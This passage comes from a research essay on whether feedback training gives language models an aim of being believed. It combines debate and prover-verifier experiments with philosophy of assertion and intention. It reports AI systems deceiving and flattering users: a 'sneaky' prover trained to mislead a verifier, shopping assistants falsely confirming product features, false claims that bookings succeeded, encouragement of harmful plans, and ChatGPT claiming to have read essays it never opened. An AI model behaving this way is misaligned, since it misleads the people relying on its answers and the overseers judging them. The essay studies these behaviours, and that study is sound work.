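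Chatbots don't normally have to defend a randomly chosen answer, so Kenton and colleagues separately examined the cases where the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, judges were just as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. A model would gain no approval from such judges by becoming more accurate. When the adviser had an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones.

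This trade-off can make debate look worse than it is. On the tasks with a hidden article, the adviser's own choice was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. Judges on those tasks were more accurate with a single adviser than in the corresponding debates. But a judge who always agrees gives a training process no information about which answers to reward.

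### Critics whose claims the judge checks

Experiments with more recent models show more clearly when an opponent helps. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and neither had to argue for something it would have rejected. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

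The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, adding the critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points and lowered the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the one successful pairing where the researchers tried it.

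In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said, for example by running through a suggested counterexample. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the two sides instead of checking them. One such judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the solution's author, but in only 16–31% when a critic was also present. It seems to have relied on the disagreement instead of checking the solution itself.

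Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing, so a developer could get most of the gain from a single independent critique.

These experiments measured how well judges did with models instructed to argue. They didn't train any model on the judges' verdicts, which might teach it to make objections that sound good but are hard to check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train with a critic in their Google DeepMind experiment, and reported less reward hacking.

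### Training one model to help a verifier and to fool it

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained the judge along with the model it judged. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right.

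For each problem, the prover received one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned a reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier. The training ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds and the known answers.
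2. The prover learned, in both roles, to get higher scores from the new verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions joined the verifier's examples for the next round.

Each round thus showed the verifier the tricks that had worked on its predecessors. An ordinary reward model never gets this lesson.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. Kirchner and colleagues also had people check solutions under time pressure. Their accuracy rose over the rounds for the helpful prover's solutions and fell for the sneaky prover's. Although neither prover had trained on human verdicts, learning to convince a small verifier had made correct solutions easier for people to check and the errors in wrong ones harder to find.

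The sneaky prover is a case of intended sophistry because its developers rewarded it for misleading, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions people found hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

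In both roles, the prover earned reward for raising the same verifier's confidence, but one role also required its solution to be right and the other required it to be wrong. The researchers could impose that requirement only because they had the answers. Ordinary feedback training has no such requirement, so whether it favours truth depends on how well the judge can check an answer and whether anyone who knows more than the judge has a chance to object.

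## Whether a chatbot's answers are speech acts

The experiments measured how often people and AI judges accepted a model's answers. Their acceptance doesn't establish that the model convinced them, since a mirage can make a traveller believe there is water ahead without telling him anything. A speaker performs Austin's perlocutionary acts, such as convincing, by saying something. If a chatbot never says anything, its answers can cause belief, but the chatbot has not performed the act of convincing anyone. This holds even if people can convince others by accident, as Ball argues, because they must still have said something.

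Whether chatbots speak is a different question from whether they aim to be believed. Someone who plants a handkerchief at a murder scene is trying to make people believe something without saying anything. But the reasons for denying that chatbots speak may also bear on whether they have aims. If the reason is that they have no intentions, then they also can't aim at anything in the way a person does. They might still have aims if the only reason is that nobody can hold them responsible.

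DeVilling finds all three of Austin's acts in a chatbot's output. When a model with no access to a calendar produces the sentence "The meeting is at 3 PM", he holds that it utters the sentence, asserts it as something it knows, and gets the user to rely on it. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) separates telling from convincing. On its view, a chatbot that says glue is good on pizza is only carrying out a social practice of convincing that it learned in training, even if we believe it is telling us something. Other philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's output even contains words.

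### The case for chatbot assertion

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Many philosophers think that assertion aims at truth or has the function of producing true beliefs. Informing people may likewise be part of the function of chatbots' answers, since people use chatbots largely because the answers are often informative, and this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist.

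Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. People worry when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes one into a short story they asked for, so they already treat only some outputs as claims. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) describes such differences as differences in norms. Someone reading aloud only has to say what is on the page, whatever she believes, whereas someone making an assertion should know or believe what she says.

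Finally, advanced chatbots can give reasons for a claim and often withdraw it when a user shows that it is wrong, much as people do after asserting something. This is weaker evidence of assertion than it looks, because we expect someone who asserts a thing to defend it against a bad objection as well as to drop it after a good one. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, every post-trained model sometimes gave up an answer because the user objected.

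### Four objections and a toddler

One objection is that a system trained on text can't understand words such as "red". Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person grasps part of what "red" means, and mathematical and moral words depend less on the senses.

Asserting a claim also seems to require being able to believe or disbelieve it and intending to speak. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone hasn't asserted it, and ants that happened to trace the sentence in sand wouldn't even have said it. Williams and Bayne point to experiments on language models' internal activity that bear on whether the models have such attitudes. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true, and by shifting this activity they could make the models treat false statements as true. Todd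 and colleagues found patterns that seemed to represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering them.

Williams and Bayne conclude that models may have states somewhat like beliefs and intentions. But the evidence about tasks doesn't show that models intend anyone to believe their answers, which is the intention that matters most here. A state that makes a model translate a sentence may resemble an intention to translate without involving any intention that someone believe the result.

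Grice's analysis of meaning requires speakers to think about their hearers' minds. Tests up to 2024 mostly found that language models' reasoning about other minds was brittle. Williams and Bayne answer that the analysis may be too demanding even for adults, who often talk without working out what their listeners think.

The remaining objection is that the norms of assertion may not apply to chatbots. Perhaps nobody can assert anything unless those norms apply to them, just as nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are in force. Philosophers disagree about what makes the norms apply, but a speaker may have to understand them or commit to them. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots mostly behave as the norms require, and so may understand them at least implicitly.

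Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which fall between asserting and not asserting. A toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today may not fully understand the word or what her father knows, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Children acquire the abilities behind assertion bit by bit, and chatbots may have some of these abilities in incomplete form, though in a different mixture. Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, deny that anyone can assert something to a degree. Their view is hard to reconcile with how children develop, because it would be strange if a child began to assert on a particular day.

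Other compromises avoid crediting the chatbot with any of these abilities. Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks the words as his proxy, but the request is his. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats a conversation with a chatbot as make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box in a game about fire engines. Williams and Bayne object to the proxy view that usually nobody is using a general-purpose chatbot to send a particular message. They also think the make-believe view wrongly implies that a chatbot is no closer to being a speaker than a calculator is, only a better prop.

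### What function training for approval would confer

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an asserter must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, their purpose must be to state what is true), and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it.

They hold that a model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Pretraining doesn't reward accuracy, so the function of the model's output is at most to be statistically probable. Further training may change this if it rewards correctness or groundedness (how well evidence supports an answer). The model then produces certain sentences because similar ones were true or well supported, so its outputs may acquire the function of being true.

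Whether training for approval gives a model's outputs a descriptive function depends on why evaluators approve. If they accept answers because they have checked them, truth explains the reward, and the outputs may gain a descriptive function just as they would from training for correctness. Zhou's judge, which worked out each problem before looking for a matching answer, would have this effect where its own solutions were reliable. But the AI customer in the shopping experiments rewarded a false "yes" about a product as readily as a true one. Training on such verdicts would give the answer the function of satisfying the customer, which isn't a descriptive function.

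If only training settles the function of an output, then a model that learned to convince people whatever the facts would, oddly, not be asserting anything, even falsehoods. Yet a swindler keeps using his patter because it brings in money, and he certainly makes assertions. The best solution is to assign the descriptive function to the general practice of making and relying on claims, which the swindler exploits. People keep listening to claims because enough of them are true, and his patter works only because his victims take it for an ordinary claim. The shopping assistant's "yes" depends on the same practice. Training for approval therefore seems a poor reason to deny that a chatbot makes assertions, though it may well be relevant to what those assertions are for.

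Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement is harder to meet. They argue that sanctioning works only if:

1. listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is;
2. the speaker is sensitive to this;
3. losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, so it meets the first condition. It may also meet the second, because human judgments of a model's credibility during feedback training shape its later answers. But Butlin and Viebahn think nothing is good or bad for current systems, because that would require them to be conscious or to care about something. They compare these systems to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees.

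The thermometer example shows that the first two conditions aren't enough, but not that the missing condition is an interest in being believed. As Williams and Bayne point out, the thermometer also can't explain or defend its readings and has no abstract states resembling beliefs. If an engineer gave it those abilities, it would be harder to deny that it makes assertions.

### Intentions, commitments and the listener's rights

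Some sceptics argue that a chatbot's answers have no meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any expression has many possible interpretations, that only the speaker's intentions settle which one applies, and that models lack such intentions. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues instead that speech acts require understanding other minds, that this means understanding causes, and that models can't learn or understand causal relations.

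Feedback training gives some reason to doubt the first step of Tiehen's argument. Unlike pretraining, it adjusts a model according to how a judge responds to the model's own answers, which is closer to learning by experiment. But the model receives only a score, so it might learn which answers earn approval without representing the beliefs that lead the judge to approve.

A more general reply is that intentions don't determine which speech act someone has performed. Cousens, in a workshop paper on speech act theory, ties speech acts to the "conversational score", a running record of what has happened in a conversation and what the participants may take for granted. When a shop's chatbot answers that a vacuum cleaner has a HEPA filter, the customer goes on to ask about the price, and both sides treat the filter as settled. On this account, that change in the score makes the answer an assertion.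 Cousens accepts that this means giving up some established views. The account also needs a way to rule out the ants' trail in the sand as an assertion, even if two walkers read it and began discussing Chad.

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) likewise suggests abstracting from the human features of existing theories until some notion of assertion fits machines. Williams and Bayne are right that this is only a proposal so far, since someone still has to produce the new theory and show it is better than the old ones.

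In the conference lecture *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) argues that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to having good reasons for it. If a friend says that the bank is shut and someone later challenges the claim, the listener can refer the challenge back to the friend. Schlangen argues that a commitment must have consequences when broken, and that only a person with reasons to care about himself can suffer them. A chatbot can't, since a company can restore it from a backup, so Schlangen calls its version assertion′. An assertion′ can produce a belief in the listener without giving the listener a right to that belief.

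Users can abandon an unreliable chatbot and developers can retrain it, but Schlangen regards this as accountability only in aggregate, which does not help the person who relied on one particular answer. A better reply is that people can be entitled to a belief without anyone being committed to its truth, as they are when they read a reliable thermometer. This defends the belief but treats the chatbot as an instrument, so its output would be evidence for a conclusion and the chatbot would not have told anyone anything.

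### Dust, coughs and English sentences

Mitchell Green tried to find something less demanding that chatbots clearly do. Austin had identified the phatic act, the part of saying something meaningful that consists of uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green notes that he can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks." He still performs a phatic act if he is sensitive to the sentence's grammar. If dust happened to settle on the floor in the shape of those letters, it would not form words, because grammar would not have influenced where it fell.

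Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. He takes no position on whether they also make assertions. His conclusion about meaning answers much of the argument that the outputs are meaningless, because words can keep their meaning in a language even when the speaker means nothing by them. When a name such as "Aristotle" could refer to either of two people, context may settle which one is meant. Sometimes nothing settles it, as also happens when people talk.

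In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that even a phatic act requires an intention. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that the speaker intends them to belong to it. An English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said the word. Koch assumes that models have no intentions and therefore concludes that they perform no phatic acts.

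The cough doesn't refute Green, because the cougher's knowledge of English played no part in producing it. In that respect it resembles the dust, whereas a model's grasp of English grammar shapes every sentence it writes. Elsewhere, Koch thinks that names in a model's output refer to people and things because developers built the model to continue the usage in its training text, and that this design substitutes for a human speaker's intention. He would need to explain why the same design can't also make the model's words count as English.

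Green therefore has the stronger argument here, but this doesn't settle whether chatbots convince anyone by speaking. If he uttered his Swahili sentence near someone who knew the language, she might look around for a dog. He would have uttered a real sentence and caused a real belief without telling her that a dog was barking.

### When nobody owes an apology

Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. Someone who wrongly tells a friend that a film starts at eight owes that friend an apology or an excuse. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that with chatbots, nobody bears these obligations. He imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. It agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't, or it reports sunshine when it is raining. Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, but this Alexa is working as advertised, since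 everyone knew it would make mistakes while it learned. Nobody at Amazon controlled or could have predicted what it said, and the chatbot doesn't seem able to bear responsibility.

Löhr says we can either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or conclude that they don't speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. He prefers to extend responsibility. He doesn't think treating the chatbot as a company's proxy solves the problem because, although a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa is dealing with Amazon, Alexa's remarks about the weather aren't Amazon's.

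Toddlers' speech suggests that someone can make a remark even when no one is to blame for it. If a child says "Zoo!" on a day when she went to the park, we don't hold her to it as we would an adult, and her parents haven't asserted anything false. We still have no difficulty describing what she did.

*Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) argues that models are sensitive to the norms of language without being responsible for keeping them. Treating this sensitivity as responsibility could let developers, and the organisations that use their models, avoid answering for the harm they do. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website invites customers to rely on the answers, so it may owe a refund when an answer is false, even if neither the shop nor the chatbot asserted anything.

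### Convincing as an act or as a cause

Most of these accounts are about assertion and not about convincing. The last column of the table applies Austin's definition to each of them.

| Account | Does the output assert? | How can it convince? |
|---|---|---|
| DeVilling | Yes | As an act |
| Williams and Bayne | In part | As an act, in part |
| Löhr | Yes, if chatbots can be responsible | As an act, on the same condition |
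| Nickel | Yes, for the person or company behind it | As that person's or company's act |
| Green | Left open | Left open |
| Mallory | Only in make-believe | As a cause |
| Butlin and Viebahn | No | As a cause, unless chatbots can perform other speech acts |
| Schlangen | No | As a cause |
| Koch | No, if models lack intentions | As a cause |
| *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* | No | As a cause |

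Williams and Bayne's graded view fits the evidence best, because chatbots have some of the abilities behind assertion and the other accounts mostly differ in which ability they treat as essential. But even if a chatbot's answers only cause belief, as a mirage does, without asserting anything, feedback training makes certain kinds of answer more common because earlier evaluators accepted them, whereas travellers' belief in a mirage doesn't make later mirages more convincing.

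## Whether feedback training gives a model the aim of being believed

Feedback training keeps the kinds of answer that earlier evaluators accepted, much as birds' mistakes kept the wasp-like stripes of the hoverfly, a harmless insect. Birds that mistake a hoverfly for a wasp leave it alone, so the hoverflies that looked most like wasps left the most offspring. The stripes have the function of misleading birds, though a hoverfly presumably isn't trying to mislead anything. A swindler, by contrast, misleads people on purpose. Whether feedback training can make a model more like the swindler than the hoverfly depends partly on what counts as having an aim and partly on how trained models behave.

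People who credit models with an aim of being believed seldom set out their reasons in full. The following argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any of them:

1. Feedback training retains whatever wins approval.
2. Answers win approval by seeming right, not by being right.
3. The effect for which training retains a behaviour is what the behaviour aims at.
4. Aiming to be believed whether or not one is right is a perlocutionary aim and not an informative one.

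If all four premises are true, feedback training produces models that aim to convince people rather than inform them. The first premise is roughly right, though training can retain only behavior that a model already produces occasionally, and it also retains habits that merely accompanied the ones evaluators liked. The fourth only applies the distinction between an informer and a mere convincer. Most of the disagreement concerns the second and third.

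### Approval without belief

Evaluators can approve of an answer without believing it. Someone comparing two wrong answers picks the less bad one, and a user may click the thumbs-up because the tone was kind. In much feedback training, the score comes from a reward model, which isn't a listener in any ordinary sense. An AI judge that reasons about an answer before grading it is more like one, but the training algorithm still receives only the grade. So at most, the argument could show that a model's answers aim at high scores. Aiming to win a person's approval would still be perlocutionary, because approval is an effect on that person, but it would not be the same as aiming to be believed.

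The contrast between seeming right and being right is also ambiguous. It may mean that evaluators can respond only to what they notice, so being right helps an answer only by making it look right. That is true of every evaluator. A pupil who learned long division from a teacher's marking also earned each tick with work that looked right to the teacher, and we don't conclude that she aims to convince people of her answers whether or not they are right.

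The premise may instead mean that being right makes no difference to approval. This was nearly true in the shopping experiments, where the AI customer approved of a false "yes" as much as a true one. Elsewhere the premise is false. The raters that Sharma and colleagues studied tended to prefer truthful answers, other things being equal, and the model in Chandna and colleagues' rerun became much more accurate once the whole story was available. So the premise describes only some ways of doing feedback training.

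Butlin and Viebahn argue that training for correctness can retain answers because they are true. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) goes further and argues that feedback training can do the same. In his example, Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people have heard. A model whose task is to predict the next word still succeeds with "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. Williams thinks feedback changes the task. Developers ask evaluators whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, so an answer may get a low rating because it is false, and the truth then helps to explain what the model does later.

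*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Coelho Mollo and Millière, makes a similar argument, emphasising that human raters rank answers according to explicit norms. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes their clearest case, in which fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce outputs labelled "true".

But the Kraków example also raises a difficulty for feedback. If the evaluators haven't heard about the move, they will approve of "Warsaw" and reject "Kraków". The truth explains their ratings only when they know it or can find out. Otherwise the ratings follow what the evaluators believe, which often matches the truth, just as the most likely next word often does. Iwan Williams doesn't count that kind of match as tracking the truth in pretraining, and he would need a reason to count it in feedback training.

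### What it takes to have an aim

The third premise is that a behaviour aims at the effect that led training to retain it. This is a claim about aims in general, which philosophers disagree about.

Grice explained communication by what speakers intend, and an intention is something the speaker has now. A history of reward might produce an intention, or it might produce a habit that works without one. For example, a comedian may pause before his punchlines because audiences laughed more when he did, without ever noticing that he pauses. Although he tells the joke to get a laugh, it would be odd to say that he pauses to get one. If aims are intentions, the third premise is false, because two speakers with the same history could differ in what they intend.

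Ruth Millikan's theory of functions gives the premise its best support. She holds that a trait's function is the effect that explains why traits of that kind have persisted. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to thump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive and thumping was only a side effect. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models. The function of a setting of the model's parameters would be to do whatever reduced the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

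As *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, it is less clear that training a model counts as selection in the required sense, because evolution keeps some organisms and loses others, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a single network. Iwan Williams avoids the problem by adopting the philosopher Nicholas Shea's broader theory, in which learning from feedback can establish functions as natural selection does, because both stabilise some behaviours and not others.

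Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* shows how to apply such a theory. In a toy where balls fall through a series of ever smaller holes, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. The shopping experiments can be read the same way. When a product had the feature, training favoured a true answer, but it didn't favour that answer for being true, because a false "yes" earned as much.

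A selected function is very different from a swindler's intention to deceive. The hoverfly's stripes have the function of producing a false belief, or something like a belief, in birds, but the fly has no goal in having them. This theory therefore makes the third premise nearly true by definition, but only in a sense of "aim" that also applies to the stripes.

According to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it will do. Someone playing chess against a computer can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, however its engineers built it. On this view, a model's training history is only evidence about its aim. The model aims to be believed if that assumption predicts its answers better than a simpler one, such as that it gives the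 kinds of answer people have liked. In most conversations the two assumptions predict the same thing. They differ when the usual kind of answer would fail to convince, because a model that wanted to be believed would then try something else.

Williams and colleagues seem to have observed a change of this sort in their booking conversations. When they filtered out the false claims of success, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. This change came from further training, not from the finished model noticing that one method had failed and choosing another.

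### A causal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can apply to machines. An agent that chose action $a$ intended it to cause an outcome if another action $a'$ would have been just as good for the agent had $a'$ been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

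Suppose a shop's assistant values customers' approval, and a customer asks about a filter that the vacuum cleaner doesn't have. Whether the assistant intends her to believe in the filter depends on where the approval comes from. With invented figures, the chance of approval might be:

| What approval depends on | Assistant claims a filter | Assistant tells the truth | Assistant tells the truth, but the customer believes in the filter anyway |
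|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's belief | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| The assistant's words | 90% | 40% | 40% |

In both rows the assistant does best by claiming that there is a filter. In the top row, it makes the claim in order to make the customer believe it, because telling the truth would do just as well if she were certain to believe in the filter anyway. In the bottom row, her belief doesn't affect how well the assistant does, so it is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. Training against a reward model resembles the bottom row, because the score depends only on the text.

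Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that doesn't require knowing what the agent values. A researcher makes the outcome certain in advance and checks whether the behaviour changes. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

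The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A mechanical application of the definition would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already had the knowledge, which was all the researchers wanted it to do. Telling a shopping assistant that the customer is already convinced could also have unintended effects.

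Very simple systems can pass the test. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a small war game in which a signaller is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise. The signaller can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees its choice wants to attack only if it is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which is retreating if it is weak. If a weak signaller retreats, the opponent attacks and the signaller gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent takes it for strong and doesn't attack, so it gets 2. It would get 3 for retreating if the opponent were certain not to attack, so a weak signaller defends to prevent the attack.

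A minimal learning program found this strategy, and it deceives the opponent under the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use. The program intends to influence the opponent's decision, and the opponent has a false belief that the program doesn't share. The definition would cover Frankfurt's bullshitter as well as the liar, since a speaker with no view doesn't share the belief either. But the required intention is about what the opponent does, and the program doesn't need to represent what the opponent thinks. A chatbot could in the same sense intend a user to click or buy something without intending anyone to believe anything.

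### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Even if training rewards approval, the trained model may not pursue it. The LessWrong post *two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that shapes an agent from the states of the world the agent tries to bring about. It cites the AI researcher Alex Turner, who has argued that a trained agent does not optimise for reward.

Turner reasons that when an answer earns a high reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever processing inside the network produced it. If the answer came from tracking the plot of a story, training strengthens plot tracking. Processing that concerns reward grows stronger only if it was already happening and contributed to the answer. Selecting agents by their reward also doesn't guarantee that they will seek reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most people want food, company and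 sleep much more steadily than they want descendants. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably came with it, and an agent may end up pursuing any of those things.

This counts against the third premise, but equally against the optimistic inference that a model rewarded for correct answers must want to be correct. In both cases, we know which reward shaped the model, but we have to find out separately what the model now does.

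The argument is weaker for language models than for an agent trained from scratch. Web text is full of examiners, reviewers, customers and salesmen, so a pretrained model may already do some processing to predict what a grader wants to hear. If that processing helps to produce an approved answer, feedback training will strengthen it. Turner has since accepted that RLHF may have this effect. Whether it does has to be tested empirically, because it can't be inferred from the reward alone.

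### The frog and the fly

Philosophers who explain aims by history have argued for decades about what a frog's snap is for. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move. Where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were flies, and flies were food. A frog will also snap at a small dark pellet tossed past it. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the snap is for catching flies, getting food or hitting small dark things. For most of the frog's ancestors, these were the same event.

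Iwan Williams, again following Shea, rules out small dark things because eating kept frogs alive, and the colour and size of what they ate did not. He doesn't choose between flies and nutritious objects. Sober's distinction doesn't help much here, since flies kept frogs alive by being nutritious. Both descriptions are therefore part of the same explanation of the frogs' survival, though nutrition is the more direct cause.

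An approved answer raises the same difficulty. Suppose an answer was true and written in a plausible style, and the evaluator believed it and approved of it. Training makes such answers more common, but what are they now for? The truth and the style both influenced the evaluator's belief, the belief influenced the approval, and the approval changed the model's parameters. Approval corresponds to nourishment because it acted on the model directly, and truth corresponds to the fly because it often led to approval. Given the same training history, someone who thinks the frog is after flies should be willing to say that the model is after truth, at least where its evaluators could recognise it, while someone who thinks the frog is after food should say that the model is after approval.

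A model's training history can rule out a possible aim if the possible aims would have led to different answers during training. The shopping assistant's false answers earned as much reward as its true ones, which rules out truth as the aim. The history doesn't show whether the assistant learned to seek belief, to seek approval, or to talk about products in a reassuring way, because the AI customer rewarded all three together.

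Ward and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers trained an agent on that version and then moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. By the causal test, the agent hadn't intended to get the coin, since having the coin directly in front of it made no difference to what it did. An agent trained with coins in many positions went for the coin wherever it was.

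Developers could design feedback training to separate a model's possible aims, much as varying the coin's position did in CoinRun. To separate being correct from being believed, they could include questions whose right answers look wrong to most people and have experts or tests supply the reward. To separate being believed from being approved of, they could include answers that evaluators believe but would reject for some other reason, such as rudeness. However, training on the varied CoinRun levels produced a different agent and didn't reveal what the original one had been pursuing. Better feedback training would likewise produce a model with a clearer aim, without showing what the older model had been aiming for.

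### Ignorance, style, agreeableness and indifference

Suppose that a model makes a false claim and a listener accepts it. Besides an aim of being believed, at least four things could explain the claim:

- **Ignorance:** the model has no better information and produces its best guess.
- **Learned style:** the model has picked up ways of writing that evaluators liked, such as a consistent argument with quotations, and uses them whether its answer is right or wrong.
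- **Agreeableness:** the model says what the listener already thinks or hopes to hear.
- **Indifference:** what the model claims doesn't depend on whether it is true.

Transcripts of conversations rarely distinguish between them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it links, and it praised the essays lavishly without having retrieved any. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it had read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. After she objected, it admitted that it couldn't open some of the links but still falsely implied that it had read other essays.

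ChatGPT may not have been bluffing, even though it seemed to admit only as much as it had to. People who share their writing usually hope for praise, so agreeableness would produce the compliments and then, once she was annoyed, the apology. Replies to shared essays also tend to contain praise. Stone and Stojnić attribute the flattery to training on raters' preferences and the invented quotations to the way models generate likely text. They can call ChatGPT's statements false without attributing any intention to it.

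The explanations do make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one feature of the situation and leaves the trained model alone:

| Explanation | The listener can now check the claim | The model faces a different listener | The model now has the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No change | No change | Most false claims disappear |
| Learned style | No change | No change | The style stays the same, right or wrong |
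| Agreeableness | No change if the listener's wishes stay the same | Claims follow the new listener's opinions and wishes | False claims remain where the listener wants them |
| Indifference | No prediction | No prediction | No change |
| Aim of being believed | Fewer false claims that the listener would catch | Claims and evidence suit what the new listener finds credible | False claims remain where they are more believable than the truth |

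Indifference makes no prediction in two columns because it describes only how a speaker relates to the truth. A speaker may ignore the truth out of habit, to please someone or to be believed. So even if a measure such as the Bullshit Index worked perfectly, it couldn't show that a model aimed to be believed.

The best evidence concerns whether the models had access to the truth. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had mostly not seen the stories they answered questions about, which explains many of their wrong answers. A learned style explains why those answers changed in how convincing they were, whereas missing information doesn't, because the models lacked about as much of it before training as after. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues doesn't test these explanations directly, because they trained new models, and nobody gave the original ones the whole story to see whether their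 false claims would disappear.

In the shopping experiments, the model had the truth, so ignorance doesn't explain its false answers. Its answers also depended partly on the record, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the truth. Agreeableness fits the results well, because every customer wanted the feature, and so does a habit of answering "yes" to questions about features. An aim of being believed fits no better. The model didn't need to lie to be believed, since a customer without the record would presumably also have believed an honest "no", but the lie pleased the customer more.

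Someone who just wants to be believed has a reason to lie only when the truth is harder to believe, whereas someone who wants approval has a reason to lie whenever the truth is unwelcome. The false bookings also fit a desire for approval, because a user would easily have believed that the booking had failed.

Results are mixed when the listener changes. In the simulated therapy conversations, a model encouraged harmful plans only when the user's background suggested that he would reward it for doing so. A fixed style can't explain that, but agreeableness can, because only those users wanted encouragement. The best evidence for a fixed style is that convincing answers also worked on evaluators who had taken no part in the training. The people who judged the answers about stories had supplied none of the rewards, and the wrong solutions that Zhou's model learned to give its own judge were also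 accepted by several other judges. A model that adapted its answers to each listener might have convinced them too, but those experiments didn't require it to tell judges apart.

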